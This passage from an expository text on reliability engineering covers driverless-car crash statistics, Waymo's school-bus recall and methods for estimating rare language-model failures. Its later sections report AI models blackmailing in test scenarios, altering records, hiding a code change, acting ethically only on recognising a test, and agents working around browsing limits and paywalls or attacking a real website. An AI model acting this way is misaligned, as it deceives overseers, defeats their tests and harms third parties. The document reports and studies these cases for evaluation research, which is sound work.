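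The largest adjustment to the human data is for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the baseline for "any reported injury" accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The other two rows have no such adjustment, so any unreported human crashes in those categories would make Waymo's advantage larger than the table shows.

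Waymo runs this study of its own cars, but the crash reports and baseline data are public, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. With intervals this far from zero, the data show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average human driver on similar streets in these cities. That average includes people driving drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Waymo cannot make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

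The result is also less certain for individual cities. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over the distance that Waymo drove, and Waymo had none. If Waymo drove no better than humans, it would still have about a 15 per cent chance of having none. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

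### Adding up the conditions

An average over all miles can also hide a condition that the car handles badly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to build the average from its parts. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often inputs fall into each cell in actual use, and estimate how often the system fails within it. If cell i has frequency fᵢ and failure rate λᵢ, the overall probability of failure is

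f₁λ₁ + f₂λ₂ + f₃λ₃ + …

Dong and colleagues developed this method for image classifiers and other classification networks. They make each cell so small that everything inside should get the same label, then measure the share of inputs in it that are mislabeled. The cells are the same local regions used in the robustness proofs, but a cell with a rare adversarial example gets a small failure rate instead of failing the test. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle.

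The same sum works for broader kinds of condition. Suppose a driverless car meets three:

| Condition | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000009 |
| Difficult | 0.099 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00000099 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 10⁻¹ | 0.0001 |

The total failure rate is about 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 situations, and 98 per cent of it comes from the rare condition. Making the car ten times as reliable in ordinary conditions would lower the total by less than 1 per cent. Halving the failure rate in the rare condition would nearly halve the total.

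A tester who draws situations at random needs about 29,400 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, while one who already suspects the rare condition needs only 29 trials of it. If the company then expands to a city where the condition is ten times as common, the overall failure rate rises to about one in 1,000, even though the car has not changed.

The accuracy of the sum depends on the list of conditions. If nobody has thought of a rare condition, its situations end up in the "ordinary" or "difficult" row, and a modest number of tests will probably miss the problem.

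### Testing scenarios and simulating rare failures

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation by a few quantities, such as the gap to the car ahead and how hard that car brakes, and try many combinations in simulation or on a test track. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

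Engineers test the software by putting it in simulations of crashes that human drivers had. These tests show that the software avoids many human mistakes, but human crashes include few situations that only a computer would get wrong. The engineers also have to assume that the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones.

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes *importance sampling* in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. This method concentrates tests on dangerous situations, then corrects the results for their overrepresentation. DNV's example is a car following another that may brake suddenly.

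The engineers first train a simple statistical model on the test results so far. The model predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and the engineers run their next tests near it. They then draw part of a larger set of tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal driving. Finally, they give each result a weight to correct for the extra dangerous tests:

weight = probability in normal driving / probability in the tests.

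In the example with three conditions, suppose the engineers run 1,000 tests, half drawn from normal driving and half only from the rare condition. About 500 tests then involve the rare condition, and about 50 of them fail. The rare condition makes up 0.001 of normal driving but 0.5005 of the tests, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. The weights of the 50 failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives the correct failure rate, 10⁻⁴. If all 1,000 tests had been drawn from normal driving, the engineers would probably have seen no failures.

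Drawing half the tests from normal driving protects against a bad guess about which conditions are dangerous. No result can have a weight above 2, so an unexpected failure cannot distort the estimate greatly. However, a small cluster of failures that the model did not predict is nearly as hard to find as it would be with random tests.

DNV reports tighter bounds than ordinary sampling gave for a car following another and for a drone that had to stay within a height range. These bounds depend on the simulator and on the assumed frequencies. If the rare condition is ten times as common as the engineers think, the weights are ten times too small, and so is the estimated failure rate.

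Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, allow for changes in the surroundings. They use data from one environment to estimate a range for how often a camera system makes each kind of error. A program then calculates the lowest probability of a safe run across that range. When the system moves to a new environment, they use new data to estimate how likely its error rates there are to fall within the range.

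The result is a claim with two probabilities, such as "we are 80 per cent sure that at least 99 per cent of runs here are safe". If the new environment is very different, the 80 per cent falls, so engineers know not to rely on the 99 per cent. Peper and colleagues tested the method on only two simple simulated tasks, including a car climbing a hill, so it is far from ready for city traffic.

### Passing stopped school buses

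US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains why the cars drove on.

Waymo's software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

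The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October, installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the bus.

Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so 12 citations over roughly nine weeks come to one per 1.5 million miles. That rate looks low because nearly all those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The relevant measure is how often a car drove on when it met one. Waymo's crash comparison could not reveal the problem either, because passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

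The mileage count also helped the regulator, NHTSA, when it opened an investigation in October 2025 after a single incident. NHTSA reasoned that, with so many miles driven, earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB found that five human drivers also passed the bus. This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall, so a rating for such a car has to cover the remote staff as well as the software.

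Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's schools documented another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students, and NHTSA asked whether Waymo would do so. This limit would have narrowed the operational design domain until engineers understood the failures.

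On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Waymo considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. If the specification is "no worse than human drivers", Waymo can partly defend itself with the Austin video. But Texas law forbids all drivers from passing, and if the specification is to obey that law, each violation is a counterexample, however few there are per mile.

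### The United Nations rules

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules require the systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's baseline, and it is harder to measure.

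Makers must have an audited system for managing safety over the car's whole life, show that their simulations are credible, record safety-related data and report how the cars perform on the road. They must also argue in a safety case (the carmakers' term for an assurance case) that the risk is not unreasonable. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes the rules as relying more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes sense for a system whose unsafe scenarios are partly unknown, but the result then depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge the argument.

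The regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice to member countries (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. A parallel technical regulation is open to countries such as the United States that do not use this approval system, but it takes effect only through each country's own rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). China published its own mandatory standard on the day of the UN notice, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

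Work on a second phase has begun. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What a software update does to the evidence

A software release can give every car in Waymo's fleet the same fault within weeks, as happened with the school-bus release, and another release can fix them all within days. A manufacturer can't repair thousands of installed bolts this way, but the bolts also don't change after they are tested.

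Each release in effect restarts the count of failure-free miles. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use for about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, before its replacement began. If it had no serious-injury crash in that time, the zero-failure bound would put its rate of such crashes at or below about 0.21 per million miles, the same as the human baseline. Showing that its death rate was no higher than the human baseline would have taken about 20 times as many miles, or 275 million. Even at Waymo's 2026 pace, driving that far would take well over a year, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

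Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups would give the comparison too little statistical power. The pooled figures are good evidence about the company's record. They are also some evidence about the next release, provided it resembles the earlier ones and Waymo's checks catch most new faults. Waymo evaluates every release candidate against its own acceptance criteria before using it on the road.

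Summing over conditions may let engineers reuse old evidence more precisely. If they can show that an update changes the car's behaviour only in heavy rain, the estimates for dry roads still hold, and only the rainy conditions need new tests. But an update to the part of the software that predicts other road users can affect nearly every condition. In the school-bus case, such an update changed the behaviour of a feature that the engineers might reasonably have treated as already tested.

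Engineers can rerun all their known scenarios in simulation before each release, which is much faster than driving the miles again. This protects against the return of old faults and against new faults in those scenarios. To find faults in other situations, they need to monitor the cars in use. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026), from the European research platform Connected Automated Driving, described in-use safety assessment as conceptual and not yet operational. Authorities will at least need to know which software a car is running. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revision of the UN rules on updates requires an identification number for software installed after registration.

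## Language models: rating a system whose conditions cannot be listed

A carmaker can describe where its car may drive by listing road types, speeds and weather. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which takes as input whatever text someone gives it. The model reads the text as a sequence of *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and writes its answer one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

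100,000^100 = 10^500

possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and many real prompts are much longer.

Language differs from pictures in lacking a usable distance between inputs, and not in size alone. A grid over small colour pictures needed even more tests, 10^3072, but a small change to every pixel leaves a cat looking like a cat. Prompts are discrete, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how far apart two meanings are. Counting changed tokens doesn't measure this, because a paraphrase can change nearly every token and keep the meaning, while replacing "with" by "without" in a dosage instruction changes one token and reverses it.

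The rod's limit L, on how fast the output can change, has no meaning for a language model until someone defines a distance between prompts. One option is to count the tokens that differ. A 100-token prompt has about 10 million neighbours that differ in one token and about 50 trillion that differ in two. A proof that the model gives all of them the same answer would leave out most paraphrases. It would also often show that the model is wrong, because many of the neighbours need a different answer.

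Sampling needs no distance, but it can't rule out large numbers of failures when a model is heavily used. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Some users also look for ways around a model's safeguards, which shifts the operational profile towards inputs that make the model fail, as in Go.

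### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's objection

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2021 Achiam called rejecting them wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later, Achiam urged the field to write a specification with hundreds of pages of specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for different applications. Steven Byrnes quotes both remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and argues that this plan cannot work for the AI systems that matter most.

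Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and radiation it had to work under. They also had a model of how each device worked, which predicted its performance from the tolerances of its components.

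The engineers of the solar probe's instrument designed their tests to produce measurements they could compare with their model's predictions, instead of just a pass or a fail. If a beam bends half as far as they calculated, it passes, but they now know that their model is missing something. The instrument worked the first time, although nobody could rehearse the flight.

Byrnes contrasts this with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the abilities of a capable person, that founds and runs a company on its own. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for running Amazon in 1994, because parts of the business, such as cloud computing, did not exist yet. All three of the engineers' requirements are missing for an AI in that position, because nobody can describe its tasks today, the world it works in may have changed a great deal, and nobody understands its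 workings well enough to predict what it would do.

Byrnes still considers the engineers' practices the minimum for getting something to work the first time in a new situation, and the first AGI with a chance to take power irreversibly will have to behave well the first time. Byrnes expects that this AGI's specification would have to describe its motivation instead of its actions, but admits to not knowing how anyone would write or test such a specification.

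Achiam's supporters could reply that a specification only has to list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that 300 pages of specification still don't help. A capable AI trained to obey the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is, and if developers can get it to obey the spirit, one line saying "Don't do bad things" is enough.

That argument is about making the AI comply, but testers also need a specification to decide what counts as a failure. "Don't do bad things" is too vague for marking 10,000 answers about drug doses. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI companies already write very long specifications for how a chatbot should respond to, for example, requests for medical advice or questions about whether it is conscious. These specifications grow as the models become more capable. They can support the kind of partial ratings Manheim's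 critics had in mind, even if Byrnes is right that they will not be enough for an AI that runs companies.

Another commenter recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who studies industrial accidents. Engineers who use them specify the outcomes to avoid and the states in which those outcomes become possible, rather than everything a system does. If lightning must not strike a machine, for instance, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is a state to design against. This makes the specification much shorter, though someone still has to recognise the dangerous states in advance.

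Byrnes also considers the hope that AI will improve gradually enough for developers to learn by trial and error. Byrnes replies that someone who fears a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one with a tenth of the yield. But small steps help if something measurable changes before the disaster. Test pilots can often approach flutter safely because the wing's vibrations take longer to die away as the speed rises. The question is whether language models have a similar warning sign.

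### Rating one narrow task at a time

One critic of the essay proposed starting with much smaller claims. Developers might show, for example, that a single call to a language model withstands certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. The critic compared this to reliable brakes, which are worth having even though vehicle engineers don't solve every problem that cars cause in society.

Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be 99.99 per cent reliable there and still fail every time at high speed in cold rain. On this view, language models can be very reliable at a particular task in a particular situation without being robust to new situations, and engineers need a deep understanding of the system to carry a result from one situation to another. The same objection applies to any sampled result, because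 the distribution of inputs may shift. It is decisive for a general-purpose agent but much weaker for a product that only reads invoices, because ordinary software can reject any other input.

Another commenter suggested redundancy, arguing that if one AI in a thousand misbehaves, a data centre full of them could check each other. But copies of one model share all their weaknesses, so they are even more likely to fail together than the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

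*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a method for rating a model when the mix of tasks is known. It divides the model's uses into domains, such as law and coding, and those into subdomains, such as coding in Python or in C++. It treats the domains as independent, but results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, so good results in C++ raise confidence in the model's Python. The operational profile then weights the estimates, as it did for driving conditions, so the same tests can give a model different ratings for a Python programmer and a lawyer.

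HIP-LLM estimates the chance that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. This chance depends on more than the average failure rate. If the rate is known to be one in 1,000, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without failing is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or one in 500, the average is still one in 1,000, but the chance rises to 57 per cent.

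The method also gives a range of answers to reflect different prior opinions. For example, two analysts might see a coin land heads in 3 of 10 flips. Each has a prior opinion worth ten earlier flips, but one expected 20 per cent heads and the other 80. Their estimates are now 25 and 55 per cent, and an honest report would give the whole range. If they had instead seen 300 heads in 1,000 flips, their estimates would be 29.9 and 30.5 per cent, and their prior opinions would hardly matter.

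HIP-LLM assumes that every task is an independent draw from the operational profile and starts in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. This assumption fits separate questions to a chatbot but not the work of an *agent*, a model that carries out a long task by using tools such as a web browser, because a mistake in one step can affect later ones. The HIP-LLM paper says that agents need a fundamentally different approach. It also tests the method on public benchmarks, so a company would have to measure its own users' operational profile before relying on the result.

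### Three routes to the worst case

A language model can perform well on average and still fail catastrophically on a single prompt. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described three ways to improve worst-case performance: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He hoped to rule out *malign* failures, in which a model stays competent but uses its abilities for a goal that its developers did not intend. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every *benign* failure, in which a model handles something unfamiliar badly.

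In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause failures and add them to the training data. Christiano worried that the search gets harder over time. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more failures, and the system will eventually receive inputs in use that the search never reached.

The searches have become much stronger. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as its bug bounty programme, in which hundreds of people earn rewards for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. The comparison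 shows that the system searches well by human standards, but it does not show how many weaknesses both the system and the people missed.

Fixing the failures that one search finds often does little against a different search, as Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Something similar happened after models resorted to blackmail in tests that used fictional scenarios. Anthropic reported substantial progress on those tests, but researchers who looked for failures in other scenarios found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026).

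Christiano thought it would be hard to prove that a model never fails, because proofs about large networks are extremely hard and nobody knows what to prove. One idea was to use a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification and prove that a fast model agrees with it. That would still leave the problem of building the trusted model.

Both obstacles remain. Even small image transformers were hard for the tools in the 2026 verification competition, and language models are far larger, with billions of parameters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, AI is making it feasible to verify conventional software on a much larger scale, but verifying a program that a model wrote doesn't verify the model itself.

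Transparency researchers look inside the network. Christiano argued that this might work without checking every input. He reasoned that a malign failure requires competence, which a network gains only through training, so the parts responsible must also do something on the training data, though it may look harmless there. Analysts could then study those parts on familiar inputs instead of on all 10^500 prompts. A critic replied that the argument assumes the network does not generalise well beyond its training data. Christiano also warned that developers who keep removing the failures they can see inside a model may end up selecting for failures they cannot understand.

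Two of the main research teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team made a similar change and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were more promising. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

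The need for such tools is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so someone who reads its written reasoning may miss more. The UK government's AI Security Institute also expects some of the most useful monitoring techniques to become less effective, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the available techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

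Researchers have already exposed one misleading test by looking inside a model. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8 per cent.

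A bolt behaves the same way in a testing machine as in a bridge, but a model that can recognise a test creates its own distribution shift, which more tests of the same kind will not reveal. Subtracting the pattern only partly solved the problem, so 8 per cent may not be the true rate either. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as optimistic that these methods can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." They can therefore supply counterexamples, but not yet a worst-case guarantee.

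### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues looked for a warning sign that appears before any failure does. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour being studied. Testers can measure it without ever seeing a failure, for example by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.

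As the number of queries n grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to grow too. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple rule. If p is the level that only one query in n reaches, then

−log p = C / n^k,

where C and k are constants that the testers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in a small test. The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums such as the highest flood in a century. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

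Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁶. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues the pattern:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or 0.003% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or 0.04% | forecast |
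| 1 billion | 10^−1.1, or about 9% | forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. They also wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy the model's own data elsewhere. They asked these under 100,000 different *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the results instead of just the highest. The average errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

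| Forecast | Error, highest results only | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer to any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that often produce a harmful answer | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in total | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The method is clearly more accurate than the bell curve, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. For the highest probability, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false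 confidence.

The third row of the table covers a risk that a search for the single worst query would miss. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured. They think forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but small errors grow as the forecast extends further. In the example above, if the second measurement were 10^−6.5 instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for a billion queries would fall from about 9 per cent to about 1 per cent.

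The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, which will be false if users change their behaviour in response to the model. The pattern in the test queries must also continue in the real ones. Suppose one unusual phrase makes the model fail every time, and one query in ten million contains it. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the ten highest results would show no sign of it. The Pentium's five bad table cells were a fault of this kind.

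### Estimating failures without finding one

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, they picked 256 tokens that the model would very rarely choose next. They had run the model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, so they knew the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs.

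Two of their methods used importance sampling, as DNV did for driving simulations. Both methods oversampled input tokens that raised the score of the rare output. The method that chose each token separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that took account of combinations did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those.

Importance sampling works only if it finds some inputs that produce the rare output, but another method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, can work without them. For each sampled input, it records the list of numbers inside the model just before the model chooses a token, and splits the list into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the inputs. Combining every a with every b turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of the artificial samples that would produce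 the rare output.

Suppose this output requires both an extreme a and an extreme b. If two samples have an extreme a and another two have an extreme b, none of the 65,536 real samples produces the output. But four of the artificial samples do, so the estimate is four in 4.3 billion, or about one in a billion.

The calculation treats a and b as independent, although they are only known to be uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. If extreme values of a and b tend to occur together, or never do, the estimate can be far off.

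Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition in the experiments. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the decomposition method because searching for inputs is hopeless in some cases. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. Finding an input that gives a particular code could take longer than the age of the universe, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

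Developers might also use such estimates to prevent failures, by training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since the method has to find failures to learn from. With a method like quadratic logit decomposition, this training would be a new technique that works on failures nobody has found. The new technique might work on a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, if the assumed inputs were broad enough to include everything the model might receive in use.

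That is a long way off. In the experiments, each input token was independent of the others, unlike in real text, and each rare event was a single token. A harmful plan can take thousands of tokens and involve other computers. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to judge whether a long output is harmful. This would give a formal specification, but its quality would depend on the judge's accuracy.

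Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without this adjustment and added one of their own, which reaches a rare event in stages. If one sample in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach a one-in-a-billion event, and no single stage is hard to sample. They apply this method to the numbers inside the model instead of to the text.

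With equal penalties for high and low estimates, the new method was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. With a much larger penalty for low estimates, quadratic logit decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, just as a structural engineer prefers to overestimate the load. But the models were tiny, and the new method also depends on a fitted approximation of what happens inside them.

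### Unintended actions on real websites

In 2026 AI companies also gained evidence from agents working on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts a set of cases involving its Claude models into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
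- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around the limits of a browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

These failures are hard to express as a rate per prompt. Whether submitting a form is a failure depends on what the form is for and whether the website is real, so the specification has to cover the agent's surroundings as well as its text. An agent also works in a closed loop. Each page it opens becomes part of its next input, and an obstacle on one page can lead it to try routes that no tester had listed.

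According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched those transcripts for evaluations in which a model had reached the open internet. It found four cases, or about one per 120 million transcripts. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

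That average is misleading in the same way as Waymo's school-bus violations per mile. All four cases came from evaluations built by one outside partner, in which a model was supposed to attack computers in a simulation. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a company's website in four runs. Under that operating condition, the failure rate was far higher than one in 120 million.

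The false instructions only partly explain what happened. Anthropic later edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, although it acknowledged real harm was more likely. Anthropic also found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had not tried to hide anything. It thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use.

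Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This narrows the conditions in which untested models operate, much as Waymo's tighter weather limits did for its cars. It protects other people's websites but makes the evaluations less like real use, in which agents browse the live web. Testers will have to build convincing imitations of the web, and a model that recognises an imitation may behave differently.

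## Runtime guards and Safeguarded AI: verifying a checker instead of the model

When engineers cannot verify a complex component, they can sometimes verify a *runtime guard*, a simpler component that checks or overrides the complex one while it runs. The Safety Nets for ACAS Xu are limited guards that replace a network's advisory wherever a stored list contradicts it.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Suppose engineers don't trust a fast new sorting program. A short checker tests whether the program's output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the test or takes too long to arrive, a slow program that they have proved correct sorts the list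 instead. The combination sorts correctly whatever is wrong with the fast program.

Guarding a moving machine is harder, because by the time a command has visibly gone wrong it may be too late to recover.

### The Simplex design

The usual arrangement for machines is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller does less, and may do no more than stop the machine. A safety monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the safe controller when necessary. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

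Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall, and the safe controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The monitor also has to allow for the worst the network could do before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel another 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, the monitor must switch to the safe controller if the wall is less than 43.2 metres away.

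To prove that this car never hits the wall, an engineer has to show that the monitor calculates correctly and on time, that the safe controller brakes when the monitor signals it to, and that the model of the car's braking and acceleration is accurate. The proof does not involve the network, which could have ten parameters or ten billion. The monitor has two inputs, distance and speed, instead of the millions of pixel values from a camera.

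For most machines, no such simple formula gives the states from which the safe controller can recover. Engineers can instead look for a quantity, rather like energy, that always falls while the safe controller is running. This gives a region of recoverable states that may be smaller than the true one but never larger, so any error is on the safe side. Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. Their other test machine was a small rover. They could not easily write equations for everything that might endanger it, so they gave it a safety envelope, which can limit things like speed and distance from obstacles. Such limits are easier to apply but depend more on the engineers' judgement.

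Nesti and colleagues also had to protect the safe controller from the network's software. They ran the two in isolated halves of one computer, so that an attack on the network's half would not disable the safe controller. The monitor can also switch to the safe controller if the network's command arrives late, which matters because neural networks often have unpredictable delays. But switching back and forth can make a machine unstable, so engineers have to design the return to the network as carefully as the switch to the safe controller.

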